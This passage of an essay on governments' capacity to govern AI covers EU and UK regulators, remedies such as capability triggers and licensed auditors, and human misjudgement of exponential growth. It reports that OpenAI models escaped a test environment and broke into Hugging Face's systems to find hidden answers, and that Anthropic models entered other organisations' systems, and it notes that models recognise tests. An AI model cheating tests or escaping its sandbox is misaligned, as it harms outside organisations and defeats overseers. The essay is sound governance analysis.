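### Bias in the choice of cases

A different choice of cases could make governments look much better or much worse. A British factory inspector warned about asbestos dust in 1898, but Britain didn't regulate it until 1931 and banned the last uses only in 1999. The American drug regulator, however, kept thalidomide off the market in the early 1960s because a reviewer, Frances Kelsey, wasn't satisfied with the evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in thousands of children elsewhere. Kelsey relied on a 1938 law, which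 supports the idea that standing authority matters. But such authority has limits. The US Environmental Protection Agency used its existing powers to ban most asbestos products in 1989, and a court overturned most of the ban two years later.

Famous warnings are also an unrepresentative sample. Dobie's examples include a 1955 manifesto on nuclear weapons by Bertrand Russell, Albert Einstein and other scientists, and *Silent Spring*, Rachel Carson's 1962 book on pesticides. People remember these partly because the dangers were real. Warnings about dangers that never materialized are easier to forget, and a list with them in it would include more governments that were right to wait.

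One remedy is to study near misses as well as disasters. In *Historical Case Study*, the political scientist Andrew Bennett recommends this for rare events. He counts two wartime uses of nuclear weapons but 13 close calls with accidental or unauthorised explosions. For AI, this would mean investigating incidents such as the Hugging Face attack as carefully as if they had ended in catastrophe.

Near misses can't remove the bias completely. If people had ever lost control of a technology so badly that nobody survived, nobody would be left to add the case to the table. People therefore recovered in every past case we can study, and this would be true even if recovery had been unlikely.

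## What institutional capacity consists of and whether it can be raised

Governments can raise their capacity to govern AI, and several did so in 2026, but unevenly. The European Union has strong legal powers and few specialists, while Britain has more specialists but can't compel a developer to submit to its tests. Speed is the hardest part of capacity to improve, because legislators and officials need time to think. So the most promising remedies have them decide things before an emergency.

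### Authority

The AI Office, part of the European Commission, supervises general-purpose models across the EU. It can request information, get access to a model to evaluate it and require a company to reduce a risk, according to the law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026). In serious cases it can ask a company to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. The OECD gives the maximum fine for breaking the rules on these models as €15 million or 3% of worldwide annual turnover. For a company with €50 billion in turnover, 3% would be €1.5 billion.

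The AI Office could not use these powers until 2 August 2026, a year after the duties began. Wilson Sonsini reports that the Office prefers to start with a "technical compliance dialogue", in which its staff raise questions with the company and turn to formal powers only if the answers don't satisfy them. This saves effort for a small office, but it also gives a reluctant company an easy way to delay.

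Britain's AI Security Institute and the US Commerce Department's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (called the AI Safety Institute until June 2025) test models by agreement with developers, and neither can insist if a developer refuses. Companies may well tell an institute more if it can't punish them, but they are most likely to refuse testing when they have something to hide.

### Expertise and money

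The European Commission's AI Office had more than 140 staff earlier in 2026, including over 40 in its safety unit (Pisonero Hernández, *40 of 140 staff members of European Commission's AI Office*). The Next Web's *Europe gets its AI enforcement powers on Sunday* reported 36 people in the unit that evaluates the most advanced models. At the end of July, the Commission announced 38 more staff for the Office (McNeil, 2026, *Brussels responds to explosion of AI risks with a new team*). That may still be too few, as Axel Voss, a member of the European Parliament, had argued that the safety and compliance units alone needed at least 200.

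Transformer's *Hiring struggles are plaguing the EU AI Office* explains why recruiting there was hard in 2025. The Office advertised salaries of $55,000 to $120,000, while technical staff at the leading AI companies could easily earn more than $1 million. It can hire only EU citizens and is under pressure to balance 27 nationalities. Hiring was so slow that some candidates took other jobs. Applications for lead scientific adviser closed in December 2024, and the post was still empty the following September. The European Commission has since appointed Alessandro Abate, an Oxford computer scientist, and set up a panel of 60 independent experts, according to its *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements* (2026).

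Britain avoided most of these problems. Its AI Security Institute started in 2023 and had about 250 staff by August 2025, around 90 of them technical. It now says it has more than 100 technical staff. It can pay more than usual civil service rates and hire people of nearly any nationality for many technical jobs. Transformer found that at least two people had left the AI Office for the British institute in 2025. Governments can evidently attract experts within a couple of years if they change their hiring rules. But several of the institute's leaders used to work at OpenAI or Google DeepMind, so they know the industry well but may also share its assumptions.

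The institute's budget was £66 million for 2025–26, and in October 2025 its parent department, DSIT (2025), planned £60 million for each of the next four years. A year later the government promised another £120 million (HM Treasury, *Chancellor unveils Britain's ambitious plan for AI*, 2026), which would raise the budget to £90 million a year if spread over the same four years. The AI Office began with €46.5 million, according to Transformer. In 2024, Congress allowed up to $10 million to set up the American centre.

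Google's parent company, Alphabet, invested about $91 billion in 2025, mostly in computers and data centres. That is roughly a thousand times the British institute's budget. The comparison exaggerates the problem, since testing a model costs far less than building one. But testers still need computing power and staff, and the companies can outbid them for both.

Companies can also fill the gap with gifts. The Treasury says OpenAI and Anthropic will give a new government biosecurity laboratory up to £200 million in credits for using their models, which is more than three years of the institute's original budget. The credits will help the laboratory's scientists, but they also make one part of the government depend on companies whose models another part is testing.

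Legislatures also need their own expertise, and the US Congress deliberately gave some up. In 1972 it created the Office of Technology Assessment (OTA) to explain new technologies to its members. A board with equal numbers from each party and each chamber oversaw the office, which produced about 750 studies. After the Republicans won control of Congress in 1994, they wanted to cut Congress's own spending first, and OTA closed in September 1995. At the time, it had about 140 permanent staff, roughly as many as the whole AI Office had in early 2026, and cost about $22 million a year. Congress stopped funding OTA but never repealed the law that created it.

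Congress had the experts at OTA and chose to do without them, so the closure is good evidence against the idea that governments lack expertise because people aren't clever enough. But keeping OTA would not have solved the problem of speed. Its critics complained that its studies arrived too late to influence votes, and a major study could take two years. At the present rate, METR's time horizon would double between six and seven times in that period. The Government Accountability Office set up a technology assessment team in 2019 that does some of OTA's old work, including shorter papers.

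A regulator is also limited by the safety methods that exist. In late November 2026, the AI Security Institute wrote to the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, that current methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). More funding would let a regulator apply today's tests to more models, but producing better tests would still require research.

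### Information and the Hugging Face incident

Regulators depend on AI companies for most of what they know about unreleased models. The Next Web reports that the AI Office and its outside evaluators struggled in 2026 to get access to some frontier models, including Anthropic's Mythos. Companies could decline requests for access at the time, but the Commission told the European Parliament that they would have to comply with requests for information and access starting in August, according to Pisonero Hernández.

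An incident in July showed how much this mattered. Two OpenAI models got out of the environment where the company was testing their cybersecurity skills and entered Hugging Face's systems. According to The Next Web, they were trying to cheat on the test by finding its hidden answers.

| Date in 2026 | Event |
|---|---|
| Mid-July | Hugging Face reports a break-in |
| 21 July | OpenAI says its models caused it |
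| 31 July | Anthropic says its models entered three other organisations' systems during tests |
| 2 August | The AI Office gains the power to demand information |
| 26 August | OpenAI and METR publish separate investigations |
| 9 October | The Commission says the AI Office has sent its first formal requests |
| 12 October | Britain announces plans for incidents involving AI agents |
| 30 November | Burnham calls for international agreement on human control of AI |

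PYMNTS's *OpenAI Models Breach Hugging Face During Cyber Evaluation* (2026) describes the OpenAI models as pre-release, so few people outside the company could have known what they could do. Brando Benifei, who leads the European Parliament's work on AI, complained that "we learned of it from a corporate blog". Hannes Bastians and Maarten Herbosch's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (2026) points out that OpenAI also disclosed the incident to the AI Office, so Benifei's "we" may not include the regulators. But both the public and the regulators relied on OpenAI to report it.

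Governments could compel very little when the news broke. The EU had required developers to assess and reduce serious risks since August 2025, but its AI Office could not supervise compliance for another 12 days. The British institute had no powers, and no US federal agency could require OpenAI to change its testing. California's SB 53 requires companies to report critical safety incidents, but a loss of control counts as one only if somebody dies or is injured. A separate clause covers models that deceive their developer, if the deception shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe.

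The AI Office acted fairly quickly once it had its powers. OpenAI and Anthropic had given it documents voluntarily, but it judged them insufficient and sent formal requests (Constantin, 2026, *‘AI must remain under human direction’*). It asked about outside evaluation, how the companies monitor the use of their models, and security, including whether the models run in environments they can't escape from. Eighty days after OpenAI's announcement, the Commission confirmed that the requests had gone out. METR's time horizon would grow by about two-thirds in that time, compared with 1,800-fold in the time it took to make the AI Act.

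The AI Act may not cover what happened. It exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and Constantin reports that lawyers think this exemption covers the companies' tests. Euronews' *EU’s AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026), the original report of the investigation, also questions whether the Act covers models that escape from a test. If the lawyers are right, the AI Office has authority over models that companies sell but little over dangerous models they are still testing.

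The duty to report incidents is also vague. Companies must tell the AI Office about "serious incidents" without undue delay, but the Act doesn't clearly define how serious an incident must be. In September, the Commission confirmed that OpenAI had filed no formal report on another incident, known as RubyGems, though the AI Office knew of it and was in contact with the company (Euractiv's *OpenAI n'a pas signalé un incident de sécurité*). Bastians and Herbosch conclude that the Hugging Face incident was reportable but that future ones may not be. Legislators could easily fix this by listing the kinds of incident that companies must report, including near misses.

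In the United States, Representatives Ted Lieu and Nathaniel Moran, from different parties, responded within days by introducing an AI Kill Switch Act, which would require developers to keep the technical ability to slow or shut down any model that cost at least $100 million to train. Congress still had no law for frontier developers in December. Britain is considering how companies should report serious AI incidents and near misses, and may strengthen a cybersecurity bill already before Parliament, according to the Cabinet Office's *Britain steps up national defences against growing AI risks* (2026).

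The Cabinet Office also warned that a major incident involving AI agents could develop faster and spread more widely than the emergencies governments are designed to handle. A regulator that needs 80 days to ask its first formal questions would be too slow to stop such an incident, though it could learn from it. The people who run the model or the systems under attack would have to stop it, so a government can help mainly by making sure beforehand that they are ready.

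### What European experts expect

Many specialists expect governments to fall behind. In *Governing rapid technological change*, Ojanen, Anttila and colleagues (2025) surveyed 29 European experts in two rounds in mid-2024. They used a *Policy Delphi*, which is meant to bring out disagreements and the reasons for them. In an ordinary Delphi study, experts answer the same questions anonymously several times and see the group's answers between rounds, which tends to bring their views together.

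The researchers invited 203 people. The first round had 22 respondents: eight academics, seven people from campaign groups and think tanks, five EU policymakers and two people from industry. They rated statements about the future for probability and desirability on five-point scales. The second round, which was mostly about policy options, had 19 respondents, 12 of whom had taken part in the first.

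In the first round, 18 of the 22 experts (reported as 81%) thought it likely or very likely that over the next ten years AI would develop too fast for governments to keep up, leaving gaps in regulation. The other four were neutral. The experts also tended to think the policies they wanted most were unlikely. For example, 86% wanted strong global institutions for AI by the end of the decade, but only 28% expected them.

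This is weak evidence that governments will fall behind. Only 14% of the people invited took part, and those who study AI governance may be more worried than most. The question also didn't define how large a gap would count as failing to keep up. One respondent objected to its premise, arguing that regulation sets out values and expectations that new technologies must conform to. On that view, the law doesn't need to change every time AI models change.

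The experts' views on remedies are more useful, since many of them know how EU regulation works in practice. They cared more about enforcement than about drafting. When asked what would keep the AI Act up to date, 84% rated sufficient resources for the AI Office and national authorities as important, while 61% said the same of a definition of AI that doesn't depend on a particular technology, one of the EU's preferred ways of making a law last. The AI Office's experience so far supports their view. The statute gave the office its powers from the start, but in 2026 politicians were still asking whether it had enough staff to use them.

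### A century of change in ten years

The philosopher William MacAskill and the researcher Fin Moorhouse worry about much faster change than these experts were asked about. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025), they ask the reader to imagine the events of 1925 to 2025 compressed into the ten years after 1925. People would have walked on the Moon by the middle of 1929. The United States would have dropped the first atomic bomb three months after starting the project to build one. The 13-day Cuban Missile Crisis would have lasted 31 hours, and President Kennedy would have had 20 minutes to decide how to answer the Soviet leader's ultimatum.

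Robert Kennedy, the president's brother, took part in the deliberations and later wrote that if the group had had to decide within 24 hours, their choice would have been "quite different and filled with far more risks". On a Soviet submarine near Cuba, an officer named Vasili Arkhipov helped persuade his captain not to fire a nuclear torpedo, and in the compressed version he would have had less than an hour to do it.

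MacAskill and Moorhouse argue that technology would speed up while human thinking, learning and conversation would not. If people also thought and acted ten times faster, nothing would change. To illustrate the mismatch, they imagine a century of normal length in which everybody is awake for only an hour and 40 minutes a day. Many institutions also keep fixed schedules for elections, budgets and sessions, and most learn by trial and error over decades.

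They think such a decade is likely because AI could do much of the world's research. They estimate that human research effort grows by less than 5% a year, while the number of AI systems that companies can run at a given level of ability grows about 25-fold, because the cost of running each one falls tenfold and available computing power rises 2.5-fold. Once AI does as much research as people do, total research effort would grow far faster than it ever has. Progress would be quickest in fields such as mathematics and computer science, and slower in drug development and other fields that need long experiments.

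Some evidence supports the first step. The AI Security Institute said in its letter that companies are using AI to build their next models, "with evidence that this is accelerating development" (Byrne, 2026, *Today's AI debate with Andy Burnham*). It also called the eventual extent of this highly uncertain. A century of progress in a decade needs much more than faster AI research, since new medicines and machines still have to work outside a computer.

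The 31-hour crisis is an illustration, not a forecast, because faster scientific discovery wouldn't have made ships cross the Atlantic ten times faster. Institutions can also speed up. Most American state legislatures met only every two years when Ogburn blamed them for delay, and nearly all now meet every year. California's motor vehicle department took six days to ban Waymo's cars from freeways. But people can't speed up their understanding of an unfamiliar danger in the same way.

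A simple formula shows how much this limit matters. Suppose a law takes *T* months to make, a share *s* of that time is human deliberation that nobody can shorten, and better tools make everything else *k* times faster. The new response time is

*T*′ = *T* × (*s* + (1 − *s*)/*k*)

The AI Act took 39 months to enter into force. If a third of that time was essential deliberation and AI had made the rest ten times faster, the Act would have taken 15.6 months. Even faster tools could not have brought it below 13. At the present rate, METR's time horizon grows about 12-fold in 13 months, compared with about 1,800-fold in 39, so faster procedures would help a great deal. If the horizon's doubling time halved to 1.8 months, it would grow about 150-fold in 13 months, and faster procedures would help much less.

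### Rules that need less lawmaking

*Delegated rulemaking* is one way around the limit. A legislature sets the aims and leaves the details to an agency, which can change them without a new law. The Commission can update the AI Act's training-compute threshold in this way. After it adopts a change, the European Parliament and the member states' governments normally have three months to object, which they can extend to six. In Ojanen and colleagues' study, 78% of the experts rated updates of this kind as important for keeping the AI Act current.

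Delegation doesn't guarantee speed, since American agency rules take four years on average. It also moves decisions from elected legislators to officials whom voters can't remove. The European right to object is a reasonable answer to this, because it preserves a veto without requiring a new vote on every detail. In the United States, a 2024 Supreme Court decision made delegation harder. Judges no longer defer to an agency's reading of an unclear statute, so an agency that applies an old law to a new kind of AI can expect to defend itself in court.

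Legislators can save more time with *capability triggers*, which are rules written in advance that take effect when a model reaches a set level of ability. For example, a law could require an outside body to check the safeguards on any model that can carry out certain cyberattacks without help before its developer may release it. Legislators would debate the rule before anyone had built such a model, so the response would then take only as long as running a test, which could be days. This makes triggers the best of the remedies against MacAskill and Moorhouse's limit.

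However, a trigger works only if its test is reliable and developers run it. Models increasingly recognise when someone is testing them, and METR's measurements become unreliable at long time horizons. A developer might also avoid running a test that could trigger new duties. Legislators often choose something easier to measure, such as the $100 million training cost in the AI Kill Switch Act. But MacAskill and Moorhouse estimate that the computing power needed to reach a given level of performance falls by about two-thirds each year. If costs fell in proportion, a developer could match today's $100 million model for about $11 million in two years, and the rule would not cover the cheaper model.

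Capability triggers help accountability because elected legislators can openly debate the conditions and the consequences. But whoever designs the test has a great deal of power over when the law applies, so a government would need enough experts of its own to check that work. Triggers also can't cover dangers nobody has thought of, which is the problem Collingridge described.

A *sunset clause* makes a law expire on a fixed date unless the legislature renews it. This gets bad rules removed sooner but doesn't help legislators write good ones faster. If the Delaney Clause of 1958 had contained one, for example, Congress might have exempted pesticide residues from the law before 1996. A sunset clause also forces legislators to look at the evidence again, which is valuable when they had to act before much of it existed.

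A good law with an expiry date can disappear because nobody got round to renewing it. An American law that protected companies when they shared information about cyber threats lapsed on 30 September 2025, during a budget dispute, and Congress restored it that November. Expiry dates also let a determined minority kill a rule by blocking a vote, without persuading the majority that the rule was wrong. For AI, it would be safer to put expiry dates on detailed technical requirements and keep the basic duties and powers permanent.

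### Licensed private auditors

Governments could also license private firms to inspect AI developers, much as accountants inspect companies' books. Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, have proposed a version of this called *regulatory markets*. The government would set required results, such as a maximum acceptable level of risk, and license private regulators to achieve them. Developers would have to hire one of these firms, and the firms would compete to find better methods.

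Auditors could expand much faster than the AI Office has. They could pay market salaries, recruit in any country and change their methods without waiting for a new rule. Their work still requires human judgment, but they let many more people exercise it at the same time. METR finished its separate investigation of the Hugging Face incident within about five weeks of OpenAI's announcement, well before the Commission said the AI Office had sent its first formal requests.

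Auditors may try to please the companies that pay them. In 2000, the accounting firm Arthur Andersen earned $25 million auditing the energy company Enron and another $27 million advising it. Enron collapsed the following year after years of misleading accounts. Competition could make this worse, because a developer might choose the most lenient auditor. A government can reduce the risk by assigning auditors itself, paying them from a levy on the industry and taking away the licences of those who miss serious problems.

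Relying on private auditors also weakens accountability. Citizens can demand documents from a public agency or vote out the government that runs it, but they can do neither with a private firm, and a developer may insist on keeping parts of an audit secret. In Ojanen and colleagues' study, 80% of respondents disagreed that the EU should keep relying on industry self-regulation through standards, conformity assessments and codes of practice. Licensed auditing would be more independent than self-regulation, but only if the state has enough expertise to tell a good audit from a bad one. Private auditors can therefore add to a competent regulator's capacity but are a poor substitute for it.

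### Governments' own use of AI

Finally, governments can use AI themselves to read thousands of public comments on a draft rule, compare the draft with existing law and search government software for weaknesses. The Cabinet Office says that two British pilot projects helped to find and fix more than 1,000 potential vulnerabilities in government systems. This work is urgent. According to The Straits Times, Burnham told a parliamentary committee on 30 November that there was evidence AI had assisted a cyberattack on Britain's work and pensions ministry the week before.

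Public bodies have been slow to adopt AI, however. In autumn 2023, the National Audit Office surveyed 87 British public bodies and found that 37% had deployed AI, typically for only one or two purposes. In the United States, the Government Accountability Office counted 282 uses of generative AI at 11 federal agencies in 2024, up from 32 the year before but still an average of only about 26 per agency. Adoption has surely risen since then, but in October 2026 Britain was only beginning to extend its use of frontier models in cyber defence beyond the two pilots.

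A committee of the British Parliament reported in 2025 that an estimated 28% of central government's computer systems were outdated, which makes it hard to connect new tools to them or get good data out of them. Governments can fix this with money and better procurement. MacAskill and Moorhouse recommend that governments act now to remove unnecessary obstacles to using advanced AI, because there may be no time once progress has accelerated.

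Australia's Robodebt scheme is a reason for caution about automating government work. Between 2015 and 2019, the government used very simple software to calculate whether people had received too much welfare, and unlawfully demanded about A$1.7 billion from more than 400,000 people. The scheme saved time partly by removing the officials who used to check each case. A modern AI system would probably make fewer crude mistakes, but its mistakes could be much harder for a court or a citizen to find.

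AI is most useful to a regulator where people can easily check its work. An engineer can confirm that a reported software flaw is real before fixing it. But an official who asks a model whether another company's model is safe cannot quickly check the answer, and may have to trust a supplier that the government is supposed to regulate. It would help to use models from several developers and to keep enough staff who can do the analysis without them. A named official should still sign the decision and be able to explain the reasons for it, even though this keeps some of the human delay that AI could otherwise remove.

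## Whether people can foresee and understand what they are building

People are bad at foreseeing rapid growth, and most forecasters underestimated AI in 2025 and 2026, so the complaint that humans are not smart enough is partly fair. But controlling a technology does not always require somebody to foresee and understand it. Societies manage many technologies that no single person fully understands, largely by learning from mistakes. That works only while the mistakes are small enough to survive.

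### Exponential growth bias

*Exponential growth bias* is the tendency to underestimate quantities that grow by repeated multiplication. In *Misperception of Exponential Growth* (1975), the psychologists Wagenaar and Sagaria gave people the first few values of a growing series and asked them to predict a later one by intuition. Often two-thirds of the participants gave answers below a tenth of the correct value. Neither instruction about exponential growth nor everyday experience of it improved their predictions.

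Timmers and Wagenaar (1977), in *Inverse statistics and misperception of exponential growth*, give the example of an index that stands at 3, 7, 20, 55 and 148 in successive years. It grows about 2.7-fold a year, so five years later it should reach about 22,000. If a series really multiplies by e^*b* each year (e is about 2.72), people's answers fit a rule in which they multiply by

*α* × e^(*βb*)

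Here *α* is a person's general willingness to name large numbers, and *β* is the share of the exponent that the person takes into account. Both would be 1 for a perfect forecaster. In the 1975 experiments, *β* was about 0.20 for most people when they saw numbers and 0.04 when they saw a graph. In the example *b* is 1, so someone with an *α* of 1 and a *β* of 0.20 multiplies by 1.22 a year and predicts about 400, which is 55 times too low.

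How well people predict exponential change depends heavily on how the figures are presented. When Timmers and Wagenaar showed 35 students falling series, the best quarter predicted correctly and most of the others did much better than people usually do with rising series. More data can make predictions worse. Wagenaar and Timmers (1978), in *Extrapolation of exponential time series is not enhanced by having more data*, showed 128 students the same growth as three, five or seven values. Those who saw three gave estimates about three times as high as those who saw seven, and their estimates were closer to the truth. With more values, each step looks smaller. Someone who follows AI news every week may therefore get a poorer sense of the trend than someone who looks once a year.

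Graphs can help people foresee exponential growth if they use a logarithmic scale, where each step up the axis multiplies the quantity by the same factor and steady exponential growth becomes a straight line. Ciccione, Sablé-Meyer and Dehaene (2022), in *Analyzing the misperception of exponential growth in graphs*, tested 521 people and found that they extended straight-line trends accurately. In an experiment during the COVID-19 pandemic, reported in *Anticipating trajectories of exponential growth*, people underestimated the spread of a disease most when the graph had an ordinary scale.

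The pandemic also showed that the bias can affect political opinions. *Correcting misperceptions of exponential coronavirus growth increases support for social distancing* (Lammers, Crusius and Gast, 2020) reports three online studies of Americans in the second half of March 2020, when US cases were doubling about every three days. In the first, participants estimated the number of cases on each of the previous five days. Their guesses were too high for the first three days and too low for the last two, so on average they underestimated the growth by 46%. Conservatives made a larger error than liberals, which suggests that the bias depends on what people have heard as well as on their arithmetic.

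In the second study, some participants first read three sentences explaining that cases were doubling every three days, not rising at a steady pace. This partly corrected the error. In the third, all participants learned the current number of cases and the doubling time, then predicted the number 15 days later, after five doublings, or a 32-fold increase. Participants who first had to estimate four intermediate values gave final answers 173% higher than the answers of those who estimated only the final number. Both kinds of help increased support for social distancing, though the studies measured opinions, not behavior. These results are more hopeful than those of 1975, perhaps because, as Lammers and colleagues suggest, people learn more readily about a threat to their own lives.

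Education offers limited protection against misjudging exponential growth. In *Intuition and exponential growth*, Schonger and Sele (2021) asked highly educated people who were aware of exponential growth bias to estimate how many cases a disease would reach. The correct answer was about a million. When they described the growth as 26% a day, 90% of participants were biased and the median answer was 15,000. When they described the same growth as doubling every three days, 67% were biased and the median was 256,000. People also tend not to notice their own errors. *Misperception of Exponential Growth*, by Cordes, Foltice and Langer, found that participants strongly overestimated their accuracy. People can use a calculator to correct their arithmetic, but only if they realise that the quantity is multiplying.

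Hamann (2022), in *On getting it right by being wrong*, argues that a seminal and still widely cited study of this bias is seriously flawed. But enough separate experiments have found the bias that the evidence for it doesn't depend on any one of them.

### A two-year forecast

Suppose a quantity has just gone from half an hour to one hour in 3.6 months, which is METR's current doubling time for AI time horizons. Two years contain 24 ÷ 3.6, or about 6.7, such periods. Someone who extends the change in a straight line adds half an hour each time and gets

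1 + 0.5 × 6.7 ≈ 4.3 hours

Someone who keeps doubling gets

2^6.7 ≈ 100 hours

A straight line and a steady doubling can both be projected from the same two observations. Over the 20 months or so in which METR's measurements rose from about an hour to 27 hours, the straight line would have given less than four hours and the doubling about 47, so doubling was the better guide, though it overshot.

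Schonger and Sele note that most growth eventually meets a limit, and that a curve that levels off may describe it better over the long run. The United States had about 200,000 coronavirus cases at the end of March 2020. If cases had kept doubling every three days, every American would have been infected by early May. A forecaster must therefore avoid exponential growth bias and also judge when growth will slow, and nobody knows when that will be for AI.

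People who underestimate growth also underestimate the benefit of slowing it. In Schonger and Sele's experiment, lengthening a disease's doubling time from three days to eight would have prevented about 984,000 cases, but the median participant estimated 82,000. For AI, doubling every 7.2 months instead of every 3.6 would reduce two years of growth from about a hundredfold to about tenfold. A voter who pictures AI progress as a straight line would expect a slowdown to achieve far less.

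### Forecasts of AI progress

Professional forecasters can use logarithmic graphs and spreadsheets, so their record on AI is a better test of their foresight than laboratory studies of intuition. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), the writer Benjamin Todd scored 18 months of forecasts. The general public and superforecasters (people with outstanding records in forecasting tournaments) underestimated progress the most. AI experts also underestimated it, but by less. Only the leaders of AI companies overestimated it, and only slightly.

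Some forecasts missed by much more than others. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annualised revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but by Todd's count it was already $100 billion in July, so they were off by several months. Todd, who was more optimistic about AI's abilities than most, expected models to score 32% by the end of the year on FrontierMath, a set of very hard mathematics problems. Models had reached 94% by September.

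Superforecasters probably understand compound growth but expected the growth to slow, as growth usually does, and this time it didn't. Expecting a slowdown is sensible in most fields, and it may be why they did well in earlier tournaments.

Eighteen months of forecasts about one technology are also little more than a single observation, however many questions they cover. If AI research speeds up, revenue and test scores will probably both beat expectations. Anyone who always predicts rapid progress will score well in such a period and badly in the next slow one. Company leaders have a commercial reason to predict rapid progress, so their good score is weak evidence of better judgment.

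Earlier forecasts often overestimated AI progress. The AI pioneer Herbert Simon wrote in 1965 that within 20 years machines would be able to do any work a man can do. In 2016 the computer scientist Geoffrey Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists, because AI would be better at the job within five years or perhaps ten. Hospitals still employ many radiologists. So Todd's scores suggest only that most people have recently been too slow to expect new capabilities, not that people always underestimate AI. The scores also don't show that people underestimate AI's dangers, because they concern progress rather than harm.

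A government can allow for this error without getting better at forecasting. It can plan for faster progress than the typical expert expects, and it can act when AI reaches a given capability instead of on a date guessed years earlier.

### Systems that nobody designed in detail

AI developers also have trouble understanding what they have already built. A language model gets its weights from training rather than from an engineer's design. An extract from Robert Wright's book *The God Test* in Fortune (2026) explains that a model therefore develops its own way of representing the meanings of words as it learns to predict the next one, without being given a dictionary. Researchers needed some time to work out how it does this. Hinton said in a 2018 lecture that such a system has plenty of linguistic knowledge, "but it wasn't put in by people".

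Researchers can recover some of this knowledge afterwards. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic traced the internal steps of one of the company's models. When the model added 36 and 59, one set of steps estimated the size of the answer while another worked out the last digit. When the researchers asked the model how it had done the sum, its answer described the school method of carrying the one. They could tell that this explanation was wrong only because they had traced the steps. Their method gave a satisfying account for about a quarter of the prompts they tried.

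This is a gap in understanding, but other technologies have had one too. Doctors gave patients aspirin for about 70 years before the pharmacologist John Vane explained in 1971 how it reduces pain and inflammation. They knew from experience what it did and roughly what dose was safe. That was enough for aspirin partly because the drug's effects didn't depend on whether anyone was observing them.

### The moral deficit

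The philosophers Ingmar Persson and Julian Savulescu think better foresight would not be enough. In *Unfit for the Future* (2012), they argue that human morality evolved in small groups with simple tools, where people could seriously affect only those near them. As a result, people care most about their relatives and friends and about the near future. They also feel less responsible for harm they merely allow, or cause jointly with millions of others. These habits did little damage when people had only simple weapons, but now a few people could cause what they call *ultimate harm*, which would make worthwhile life on Earth impossible forever.

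They add that it is usually easier to do great harm than great good. One person can kill a busload of people in a moment but will rarely have the chance to save that many. Greater intelligence could make matters worse, since it speeds up the invention of weapons without making anyone kinder. They propose *moral enhancement*, which means strengthening altruism and the sense of justice through education and, if researchers can find safe methods, through drugs or genetic changes.

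Simple arithmetic shows why people worry about powerful technology spreading. Suppose that each person with access to a catastrophic weapon has a 1 in 10,000 chance of using it in a given year. If 1,000 people have access, the chance that nobody uses it that year is about 90%. If 100,000 people do, it is about 0.005%. To get back to 90%, each person's chance of using it would have to fall to about 1 in a million.

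The same arithmetic also makes moral enhancement look impractical, because it would have to work on almost everyone, including the people least likely to volunteer. Preventing most people from getting the weapon would have the same effect without changing anyone's character.

The best-known objection comes from the philosopher John Harris, who argues that making people unable to choose wrongly would take away the freedom that gives good behaviour its value, and that reason and education are better remedies for prejudice and ignorance. Persson and Savulescu reply that someone who is kind by nature is no less free than someone who is cruel, so making a cruel person kinder need not remove any freedom. This reply seems right, at least for mild treatments that leave people able to weigh their reasons.

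But their remedy doesn't follow from their diagnosis. Rules and incentives can often make up for limited altruism, as long as enough people care about a problem to create them. The Montreal Protocol, for example, got good results even though DuPont's motives for supporting it were partly commercial.

### The ingenuity gap

In *The Ingenuity Gap* (2000), the Canadian political scientist Thomas Homer-Dixon argues that as societies become more complex and change faster, they need more ingenuity, by which he means practical ideas for solving technical and social problems. If the supply doesn't keep up, the result is an *ingenuity gap*. He thinks social ingenuity, which produces good laws and institutions, is often scarcer than technical ingenuity, and that technical ingenuity depends on it. For example, a country with corrupt courts and failing universities won't get much from its inventors.

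One of his examples is United Airlines Flight 232. In July 1989 the tail engine of a DC-10 broke apart over Iowa and cut the lines of all three hydraulic systems, which left the pilots without normal controls. An instructor who was on board as a passenger helped them steer by changing the thrust of the two remaining engines. They reached the airport at Sioux City, but the plane broke up on landing, and 184 of the 296 people on board survived. The crew were extraordinarily ingenious, but that was not enough to land the plane safely.

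The main objection is that demand for ingenuity tends to create its own supply. When a resource becomes scarce, its price rises, so people put more effort and money into finding substitutes. Computer chips fit this account well. Bloom and colleagues calculated in *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (2020) that keeping up the usual doubling of chip density took more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. As the problem became much harder, companies paid for the extra researchers.

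Homer-Dixon argues that markets are bad at supplying ingenuity when nobody has to pay for the damage, and that better political institutions can't be produced on demand. Both points apply to AI, because investors have a strong reason to pay for a more capable model and a much weaker one to pay for a good regulator. His theory is still hard to test. Social ingenuity has no unit of measurement, so a shortage is easy to claim after a failure but very difficult to measure beforehand. AI might also increase the supply of technical ideas, including ideas for making AI safer.

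### Aircraft, medicines and collective intelligence

The strongest reply to the claim that people aren't smart enough is that control doesn't depend on any one person's intelligence. The ability of a group or institution to solve problems, called *collective intelligence*, can be greater or less than that of its members. No single engineer understands every part of an airliner. Different teams design the wings, engines and software, each to a written specification, and a regulator checks the evidence before the plane carries passengers. After a crash, independent investigators publish the causes. Since 1976, American pilots have been able to report their own mistakes confidentially to NASA, so the industry can learn from errors that hurt nobody.

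*Airline safety: Still getting better?* (Barnett and Reig Torra, 2024) estimates that a passenger's risk of being killed on a flight fell from about 1 in 350,000 in 1968–77 to 1 in 13.7 million in 2018–22. A rise in human intelligence cannot explain this 39-fold improvement. The crash of Flight 232 led to better inspection of engine parts and to a valve that stops a damaged DC-10 from losing all its hydraulic fluid.

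Medicines go through a similar process. A company usually tries a new drug on a few dozen people, then on hundreds, then on thousands, and doctors report side effects after it goes on sale. This lets people use drugs that nobody fully understands, but it misses some dangers. The painkiller Vioxx went on sale in 1999, and its maker withdrew it in 2004 after a trial confirmed that it raised the risk of heart attacks and strokes. Researchers led by David Graham of the US drug regulator estimated that by then it had probably caused 88,000 to 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States.

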